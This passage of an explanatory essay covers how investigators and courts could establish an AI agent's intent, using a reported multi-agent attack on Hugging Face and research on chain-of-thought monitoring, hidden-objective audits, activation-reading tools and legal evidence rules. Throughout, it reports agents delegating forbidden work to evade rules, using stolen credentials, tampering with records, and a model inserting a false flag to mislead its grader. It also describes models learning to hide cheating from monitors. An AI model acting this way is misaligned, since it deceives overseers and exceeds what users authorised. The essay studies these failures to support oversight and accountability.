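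Nothing else in the published record shows an agent delegating to escape a prohibition. This is weak evidence that there were no other cases, because the investigators did not search for them. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, on subjects such as deceiving humans, helping peers and evading security checks, but none on agents passing on jobs they thought they were not allowed to do. The most relevant search was on team structures, and the investigators had little time to read the analysis it produced.

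The record would support a better test, because by their last visit the investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and to the reasoning just before it. Someone with the same access could compare the jobs PHASEONE[big] gave away with the jobs it kept. If it was sharing out work, both groups should contain about the same proportion of forbidden jobs. If it consistently kept the permitted jobs and gave away the forbidden ones, workload alone would not explain the pattern, and the investigator would want to check whether the reasoning before those assignments mentioned a rule.

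Delegation also seems to have eased the doubts of the agents given the tasks. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because the user had not authorised harm to outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents repeatedly asked the board for consent or a veto, as if their peers could give permission that the user had withheld. When a human employee does something wrong because a colleague said it was approved, courts seldom treat that as a complete defence.

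### An analyst from the same family

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen passwords to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they doubt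 they would have noticed if it had.

This affects some findings much more than others. Once a person has confirmed that an agent wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, the analyst's sympathies no longer matter. The counts in the motive table are less secure, because they depend on thousands of small judgements that nobody reviewed in detail. The findings that something hardly ever happened, such as agents planning to deceive humans, are the least secure, because a sympathetic or careless analyst who missed cases would report the same result.

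The record also has gaps. It covers a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, before the investigation began, and the investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Agents altered parts of the records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case that the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

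The biggest gap in the evidence is the model itself, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the attack and says even its own researchers cannot use. Nobody could therefore run a counterfactual test, such as telling fresh copies that the scorer does not read transcripts and seeing whether they still went to Hugging Face. That test would have done more to settle the dispute about the primary motive than any further reading of the agents' messages and reasoning. There were good safety reasons to lock the model away, but keeping a supervised copy might have preserved the evidence as well.

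### Is a chain of thought like a private email?

Emails are valuable in court because people write them at the time, for their own purposes, and often without thinking about a judge. The agents' reasoning was surprisingly similar. The agents believed the scorer would inspect their actions, and at least 20 percent of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of those actions. Yet they discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in disguising.

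The messages on the board are closer to email than a chain of thought is, since one agent wrote them to influence another, and they need the same caution as email. A recruiter's claim that an experiment would save hundreds of agents was meant to persuade, so it is better evidence of what the recruiter wanted than of what it believed. A chain of thought has no recipient to persuade. Unlike an email, it can also be part of the cause of the act as well as a record of it, because the model produces its next action partly from the text it has just written.

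But a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would usually have got the explanation wrong, even if every sentence in it was relevant to the question.

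However, following a hint is easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that on harder tasks, which a model cannot do without working through them in text, models could hide their intentions only with considerable help. An attack that lasts several days is such a task, which is a good reason to trust the transcripts about what the agents were trying to do. But deciding to give a job to another agent can take a single step, and a model that did so partly to avoid a rule might not need to write that down. A chain of thought in which the model states that it delegated to avoid a rule would therefore be strong evidence, while one that mentions only saving time would leave open whether the model also meant to evade the rule.

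Whether a model's reasoning reveals its intentions also depends on how the developer trains it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Companies have seen the same thing when staff learn that lawyers read their email and start using the telephone. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and suggest that this may be why the agents wrote so freely.

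A model can be wrong about why it acted even when its reasoning is candid, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. This objection is weaker for statements that go against the Hugging Face agents' interests, as when an agent admits that an action is unauthorised and takes it anyway. The agents' excuses deserve more suspicion than their admissions, as a director's would.

This kind of evidence may already be getting worse. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, or how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, had fallen in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Similar silence in Astra's transcripts would therefore be weaker evidence of innocence. The instructions that agents send each other should remain better evidence, because the recipient has to understand them, but a person still may not. Messages on the board were often so compressed that the investigators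 could not follow them without the surrounding transcript, though other agents seemed to understand them immediately.

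## Reading a model's activations: the hidden-objective audit and the CHIVE test

If an agent's messages and chain of thought never mention a rule, an investigator can still examine the model's activations, the internal values it computed while writing them. A model produces activations whether or not it states its reasons. Courts had no comparable record of what a director was thinking when he voted for a loan. An investigator who has the model and the full transcript can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. This is impossible for most of the Hugging Face agents because OpenAI has closed off access to the model.

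Activations are hard to read. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of thousands of numbers for each token at each of its layers. A single number usually means nothing by itself. Researchers have built several tools that turn these lists into words, and three matter most here.

### What the tools return

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a model's list of activations as a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Because so few entries can be active at once, many of them each come to stand for one recognisable thing. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes one built for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million entries and only about 100 active at a time. One entry responded to the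 Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Claude itself judged that just under half of the entries seemed to mean something.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, such as questions about instructions the other model had received. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

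An oracle's answers have two weaknesses as evidence. First, the oracle has to be asked a question, and the question can suggest the answer. Second, the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. Such an answer adds nothing to what the transcript already shows.

A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two extra copies of the model being read. One copy describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain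 real information about the activation.

A description can get details wrong. One description of a short poem quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking. The error rate for claims about its thinking may be different.

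The tool is also so slow that reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand, so with a long transcript an investigator has to choose where to look. In the database example, the obvious place is the agent's message to its subagent. The outputs below are invented.

| Tool | What it returns | Possible output for that message |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | labels of active entries | "access restrictions", "assigning tasks", "duplicate records" |
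| Activation oracle | an answer to a question | "Yes, the user asked the assistant not to change the database" |
| Natural-language autoencoder | a short description | "An assistant under a restriction is briefing a helper about a data problem" |

### The hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, reports the best-known success of this kind of investigation. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it.

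The researchers planted the motive in two stages, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. First the model read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the automated scorers that developers use to grade answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal it. The resulting model had dozens of odd habits and a single motive for them, to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

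Auditors had to find the reason behind the model's habits, not just the habits themselves, which makes this the closest of the experiments to what the courts were doing. The researchers had planted the reason, so they could check the auditors' answers, whereas Judge Poon never learned whether she was right about JTI Acquisition's directors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In 2025, researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional study. The successful tool may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

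Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using these autoencoders found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of audits without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for agents using other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found that a description of the model's activations mentioned "known reward model biases". This is direct evidence of a motive, but it was rare and appeared only when the researchers read the right layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

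When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without reading activations, and adding the autoencoder did not improve their results. An investigator who could choose between the documents and the activations would ask for the documents first, as a litigant would.

In *AuditBench*, a broader study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests), and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading activations. It had another model write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, and the continuations revealed the behaviour.

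Tools that worked on the models' internals helped the auditor with some of the easier models, but made it slightly worse on average with the models trained hardest not to confess. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the auditor's success rate to 22.3 percent. Models altered this way often admitted to misconduct they had no tendency towards, and the auditor wasted time on these false confessions.

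### What developers say their models believed

Developers already use these tools on real models. They release a model with a system card, a long document about its abilities and safety tests, and some cards now include statements about what the model had in mind. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: that a model considered its bypass of permissions legitimate, and that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misconduct. For the database agent, a statement like the first would suggest an honest misreading, and one like the second guilty knowledge.

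In one such case, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of its activations showed it thinking about whoever would grade the work and treating the line as a trick to mislead them. Its written output did not mention a grader.

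The false line is good evidence of concealment on its own, much as the declaration of honesty in Twyne's deed was for Coke. The activations also show whom the model meant to fool, but not why it used the macro. It might have set out to break the rule, or broken it carelessly and then covered it up.

Timing helped to separate these possibilities in a case involving Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers asked it to solve a sum with a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the point where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this conclusion and made the evidence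 much stronger than either method would have provided alone. It showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool.

The tools can also help detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. On 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic found signs in Claude's activations that it knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The signs became less frequent when researchers made test questions more realistic, as expected if they track real suspicion. But they are an imprecise measure. In the blackmail test, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the researchers had sampled only fifty tokens from each long response.

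Karvonen and colleagues raise two problems with system-card readings in general. First, most of the case studies do not report what a careful reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. Second, a statement about what a model believed usually implies that the belief caused its behavior. Learning that the model thought its bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if it would have stopped had it thought otherwise. Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 incident failed on this second point.

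### The CHIVE test

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test whether the tools help with causes. It works through real user conversations and looks for behaviour that needs explaining:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
3. An AI investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each.
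4. A separate model judges how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma had to explain a short program with a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently based its answers on the names rather than the arithmetic.

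These experiments show which edits change the behaviour, so predictions can be checked against the results without anyone planting a motive. Karvonen and colleagues showed another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. Even the edits that made no difference were plausible, because the investigator had thought every edit worth trying. Some predictors saw only the transcript and the edit, while others could also use one of the three activation-reading tools up to five times.

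None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies. It also held after another AI, Claude Fable 5, tried overnight to find better ways of using each tool. The result is more believable because several of the researchers had helped build these tools and had little reason to want it.

The predictors did use what the tools returned. In Gemma's case, one tool described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the names as the cause. But other outputs missed the cause or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

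The outputs nearly always described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but both were already in the predictor's transcript. The predictor needed the connection between them, and descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a connection for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This helps explain why the same tools had done well on planted secrets. If a model's activations refer to a fictional Oxford study while it writes a recipe, the reference stands out because nothing in the conversation prompted it. The cause of most ordinary behaviour is already visible, but so are many other things that could have caused it. Likewise, the database agent's instructions contain the rule and its actions include the delegation, so an investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports both.

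This makes even some of the tools' successes on real behaviour less impressive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian before anything in the question suggested it. This useful clue led researchers to faulty training data, which confirmed that someone had translated the questions but not the answers. But Claude Opus could also guess the cause when Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to it without the activations. It could do the same in three other published cases.

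The researchers also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. The other model did just as well. If larger models are similar, asking the database agent why it delegated may be no better than showing its transcript to another model and asking that model instead.

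Karvonen and colleagues think these results leave the question open. Most of the behaviour they studied was simple, such as a coding slip or an odd turn in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. Investigators also often rely on rare, unusually specific outputs, which an average over thousands of edits would hide. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. The tools could only read activations, because letting a predictor change them would have come close to letting it run the experiment and look up the answer.

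These are fair reasons not to dismiss the tools, and evasive delegation is more like fooling a grader than like misreading a function. But they only explain why the tools might work on harder cases, without showing that they do. The researchers themselves say that failure on simple, checkable causes is a bad sign for complicated ones, and for now they would treat any causal claim based on these tools as only suggestive.

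### From an active concept to an aim

To prove from activations that the database agent was evading the retailer's instruction, an investigator would have to establish four things:

1. The concept of a restriction was active when the agent wrote to its subagent.
2. The agent represented deleting the records as forbidden.
3. That representation caused it to delegate.
4. Escaping the rule was its aim.

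All three tools can provide evidence that a concept was active, especially if two of them agree. But that activity would prove very little, because the instruction is part of the text the agent is working from, and the concept may be just as active in an agent that is carefully obeying the instruction. Comparing the reading with readings from runs in which the agent left the records alone would show whether it is informative.

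A list of active concepts is not enough to show that the agent represented the deletion as forbidden. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. Such a system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Oracles and natural-language autoencoders return whole sentences, which could distinguish the two, but those sentences may include the tool's own inferences, much as a witness may be unable to separate what he saw from what he worked out afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their tool could describe something the activation does not contain.

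The exact sentence would matter too, because an agent that misread the instruction might also have represented deletion as forbidden, but only for itself. Ruling out a misreading would require evidence that the agent understood the retailer wanted *nobody* to delete the records.

To show that a representation caused an act, an investigator has to change the representation and see whether the act changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the description of its activations at one token and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much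 more often, and a random alteration of the same kind had less effect.

This is the best evidence so far that such a description can capture something the model acts on. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. An investigator could try the same edit on the database agent, changing "forbidden" to "allowed" just before it wrote to the subagent. If the agent then deleted the records itself, the prohibition had been its reason for delegating. It could still have misread the instruction, though, and removing the instruction and running the agent again would not rule that out either.

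No current tool can reliably show that an agent aimed to escape the rule. Chalmers explains what is missing by distinguishing a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. An agent that represents the proposition "The records are gone and I did not touch them" could expect it, want it, or merely be considering it. Only wanting it would amount to an evasive purpose, so a tool would have to identify the attitude as well as the proposition.

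He proposes a system that would keep a running log of both, which he calls thought logging. For the database agent, an incriminating log might read:

- Judgement (95 percent sure): the retailer wants the records left alone.
- Judgement (90 percent sure): the instruction does not mention subagents.
- Goal: the records are gone and I have not touched them.
- Action: ask a subagent to sort out the duplicates.

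If the goal were instead to finish the report quickly, the judgements and the action could stay the same, and the agent would only be saving effort. Chalmers also suggests recording which earlier entries led to each later one. This matters here because an agent could notice the gap in the wording without that affecting what it did next.

Such a log need not settle whether an AI has a mind, because Chalmers is willing to use "goal" in a thin sense that applies even to a thermostat set to 70 degrees, which doesn't want anything. That may be enough for a court that already accepts purposes nobody consciously thought about, as the House of Lords did with the barrister's clothes. But Chalmers expects the research to take decades, and he found that the methods available in early 2025 dealt mostly with concepts or beliefs and were little help in identifying goals.

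There has been some progress since then with natural-language autoencoders. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line showed that it already planned to end the second with "rabbit". Researchers then edited the plan to "mouse", and the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. But a planned rhyme is a very small goal, and the researchers could check it by reading the next line.

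## Getting the evidence before a court: AI records and expert proof

The retailer in the database example could not rerun the agent or read its activations without help from the companies that control it. OpenAI invited the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and they worked on its terms. Without such an invitation, the retailer would have to ask a judge for an order, possibly against two companies, since the software firm that runs the agent may have bought the model from a developer. In that case the developer would not be a party to the lawsuit, and courts protect non-parties more strongly against such orders.

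*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews lawsuits about AI and other automated systems and lists seven things that developers usually have and their opponents lack. The right-hand column applies the list to the retailer.

| Kind of access | What the retailer would use it for |
|---|---|
| Models | rerunning the decision with the instruction changed, or reading activations |
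| Data | checking whether training rewarded agents for getting forbidden work done through helpers |
| Documentation | finding out whether engineers knew that agents dropped instructions when delegating |
| Logs | reading the message to the subagent and the reasoning before it |
| Expertise | knowing what to ask for and what the results mean |
| Compute | running the agent hundreds of times |
| Infrastructure | using the developer's own software to run agents and search transcripts |

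The first four have received most of the attention, but a retailer given the model on a hard drive could do little with it without the other three.

### How developers resist

Developers sometimes argue that the other side doesn't need the evidence, because published descriptions of the system are enough, their own tests already show it works, or a human made the real decision. They also argue that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, invade users' privacy, or require an expensive search of enormous datasets. Cen and colleagues call the combined effect of these arguments a "Catch-22". A judge wants to know why the retailer needs the transcripts, but the retailer could explain this best after reading them.

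Two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the first kind of argument in cases involving TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused to give a defendant the source code, partly because patents and articles described the method and published studies had validated it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had made public. An audit of that code found that FST left out some weakly informative DNA data, which nobody could have learned from the documentation. The omission was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

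*Pickett* is more persuasive on this point, because a description of a method fits many different programs. But it is an exception, since courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele cases where the parties disputed access to the code.

The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows what can go wrong after a developer grants access. OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which lawyers for the Times and the Daily News could search its training data. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine were deleted. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the system. The newspapers then sent OpenAI a list of facts to admit or deny, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate requests. The search now matches web addresses and six-word sequences, which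 can miss an article if another site has paraphrased it.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles. By June 2025 the court had ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's outputs, even from chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced that order. But according to a Reuters report cited by Cen and colleagues, OpenAI lost its bid to keep ChatGPT logs secret in December 2025. A litigant can therefore get logs from a leading developer, though it took a large newspaper almost two years.

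Even then, the litigant depends on the developer to disclose what exists. In another copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. At a hearing, the judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me" (Atkins, 2026, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

### When one kind of access can replace another

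Cen and colleagues argue that a judge has options between full access and none, because one kind of access can often substitute for another. If the developer won't release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it could let the retailer's expert send edited instructions to the same model and count how often the model delegates. If the developer won't allow that either, its internal test results might answer some of the same questions.

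They propose a three-step test. First, the judge checks that the party asking for access cannot prove its claim with what it already has, but could if it had everything the developer has. Second, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the developer. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the least access that would reproduce the elements of the claim. Third, the developer may offer a less sensitive alternative that serves the same purpose, or accept an adverse inference.

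Suppose, using invented figures, that the minimum is a set of supervised reruns worth $200,000 to the retailer, at a risk of $50,000 to the developer. The ratio of value to risk is 4. A request for the weights, worth $3 million at a risk of $2 million, has a ratio of 1.5 and fails.

"Benefit" here means what the retailer would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own. This measure makes some sense for compute or a comparable model, which have a price, but no amount of money would recreate the transcript of the original run. Reruns, test results and documentation can help show how a model tends to behave, but they can't replace lost logs, because only the logs record what this agent wrote to its subagent.

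### What has to be preserved

Suppose the retailer discovers the missing records six weeks later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored. If a routine policy deleted the logs on day 30, before anyone expected a lawsuit, the retailer would probably get no adverse inference.

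Ezell and colleagues set out what developers, and the firms that deploy their models, should keep so that someone can establish why an agent caused harm. For a delegation, their recommendations would cover:

- **Both agents' transcripts**, including their chains of thought and the exact message that passed between them.
- **Logs from the surrounding software.** The code that carries messages between agents can shorten or rewrite them. If it cut the retailer's instruction out of the agent's message, the agent did not leave the instruction out at all.
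- **Each agent's tools and permissions, with timestamps and error messages.** These would show whether the agent really lacked the database tool, and whether it had tried to delete the records and been refused before it started the subagent.
- **The exact model version and settings**, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. A newer version might delegate for different reasons, and its activations would be different.
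- **The state of the database and other tools** before, during and after the run. Without this an investigator can't put the agent back in the same situation.

They suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent has access to sensitive tools or performs tasks where mistakes could be severe, even if nobody has reported a problem. Longer retention costs money and exposes users' private information, so they would start with a limited period and extend it if an investigation needs more time.

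The EU's AI Act will require some of this. High-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and their users will have to keep the logs for at least six months. A law in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, an agent that writes sales reports would probably not count as high-risk.

Logs also reflect choices that engineers made long before any dispute. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial describes a company that records one request in 100. That is a reasonable way to monitor a service, but there would be a 99 percent chance that the database agent's message was never recorded. The essay calls such logs the first draft of their operator's defence. In its cross-examination of the essay, the tutorial rejects that accusation of motive but keeps the practical point that a litigant should request the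 logs and also ask how the company designed its logging.

### Would a judge admit an activation reading?

Suppose the retailer gets all the records it asked for, and its expert wants to testify that the agent's activations show it was avoiding the instruction. In federal court, the retailer must first persuade the judge that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have considered whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some state courts rely mainly on general acceptance.

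Testability is the easiest criterion to satisfy, because researchers have already tested the tools on both planted motives and ordinary behaviour. But a testable method can still perform badly. In the CHIVE experiments, the tools did not help to predict causes, and the expert would be claiming that they can do something close to that.

The error rate is a bigger problem. The published figures mostly measure how often a tool finds something that researchers know is there, such as a secret word. A court would also need to know how often the tool reports evasion when an agent was only saving effort. Suppose it reported evasion in 90 of 100 runs where the agent was evading a rule, and in 60 of 100 runs where the agent was only saving effort. If the tool reported evasion, a judge who had thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the probability of evasion at only 60 percent. To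 measure these rates, researchers would have to train agents to delegate for known reasons and see whether the tool could tell those reasons apart.

*Pickett* suggests that a judge assessing peer review should look at who wrote the studies as well as where they appeared. Anthropic has published much of the evidence for natural-language autoencoders, and it also sells the models that these autoencoders are used to interpret.

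Whether researchers accept the tools depends on the claim they are used to support. Developers already use them to look for leads, and a judge could find that researchers accept them for that purpose. It would be much harder to show that researchers accept them as proof of why a model acted, because researchers who helped build such tools call causal claims based on them only suggestive.

The judge must also decide whether the expert applied the method reliably to this case. An expert who reads fifty tokens and presents only the one description that mentions a restriction has selected the evidence, so the other side should see all fifty descriptions.

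A judge might reasonably admit a narrow statement, such as that the concept of a restriction was active when the agent wrote to its subagent, but this would prove little about purpose. Evidence from rerunning the agent has a better chance of being admitted, because the expert can report how often the agent delegated with and without the instruction, and the other side can repeat the experiment.

### Proposed Rule 707

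These requirements apply to expert witnesses, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI system's output without one. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same standards to that output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the rule, published a first version in August 2025 as a rule on "machine-generated" evidence. The American Association for Justice objected that this version could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Others feared that only wealthy litigants could afford the experts.

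In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to "artificial intelligence" but recommended no action on it for now. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. A note to judges says that if nobody can explain the process, they should usually find it unreliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome this. The note also tells them to consider whether the output can be reproduced and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to reveal such details.

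The rule is still a proposal. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee heard expert panels in Boston on 15 October, where speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

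Draft Rule 707 would probably make little difference to the retailer. An activation reading needs an expert to interpret it, so the existing standards for expert testimony would apply. The draft rule probably doesn't cover the agent's message to its subagent, because the message is a record of what the agent did, not something like an expert's opinion. The rule would matter more if the software firm had a second AI system read the transcripts, then offered that system's conclusion, "no evasion found", as evidence without a witness who could explain it.

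### A witness that its owner can copy

In some ways a model is much easier to investigate than a person. It has no right to silence and no privacy in its activations, whereas a human defendant can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, and nobody can record his thoughts as he makes a decision. An investigator can also put the same question to a thousand copies of the model, none of which has access to the others' answers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules worries that an AI process cannot be cross-examined. Reruns make up for some of this, although a fresh copy cannot testify from memory about the original run.

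These advantages belong to whoever controls the model. The software firm could privately rerun the agent under twenty variations and show the court only the three that suggest an honest misreading. If its lawyers ordered the tests to prepare for trial, the rules protecting litigation material might let it withhold the rest. It has a reason to withhold them because its contract sets a higher penalty for deliberate circumvention. It can also choose a tool that rarely detects anything. The retailer has the opposite interest and could be just as selective if it had access. A judge could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to agree on the variations and the tool beforehand and to disclose every result.

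The developer's interests may differ from the firm's. The developer would rather learn that the firm's software had dropped the instruction than that its own model gets round rules, so it has a reason to cooperate with the retailer on that point. The model has no privacy to protect, but its logs contain what users wrote, and OpenAI cited users' privacy when it resisted the newspapers' requests for logs.

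### Reviewing government decisions

American courts also review decisions by government agencies, which must give reasons and keep a record. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's 2025 inventory. An AI system can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had verified the system, but a challenger could still point to a specific flaw.

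He sees two uses for interpretability. Activations might help judges check whether a system relied on the reasons it gave. They might also reveal a change in its reasoning after retraining, if the agency ran the same test cases through the old and new versions. For example, a system that assesses disability claims might switch from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence, while approving about as many people as before. Applicants would need to know about the change because they would have to present different evidence.

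The second use is more realistic, but almost any retraining will change some activations, so a difference alone does not show that the reasons have changed. A more direct check would be to alter the work history in the test cases and see whether the decisions change. The CHIVE results are discouraging for the first use. Caputo himself calls it speculative to use such methods to judge the substance of a decision, and his dossiers and audits do not depend on doing so.

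He also warns of "value laundering", in which officials make a contestable political choice and blame the system for it. An agency that wanted to refuse more claims could set a stricter threshold and attribute the refusals to the software. The software would then be the intermediary, and the evidence of purpose would be in the officials' emails and the record of who changed the threshold.
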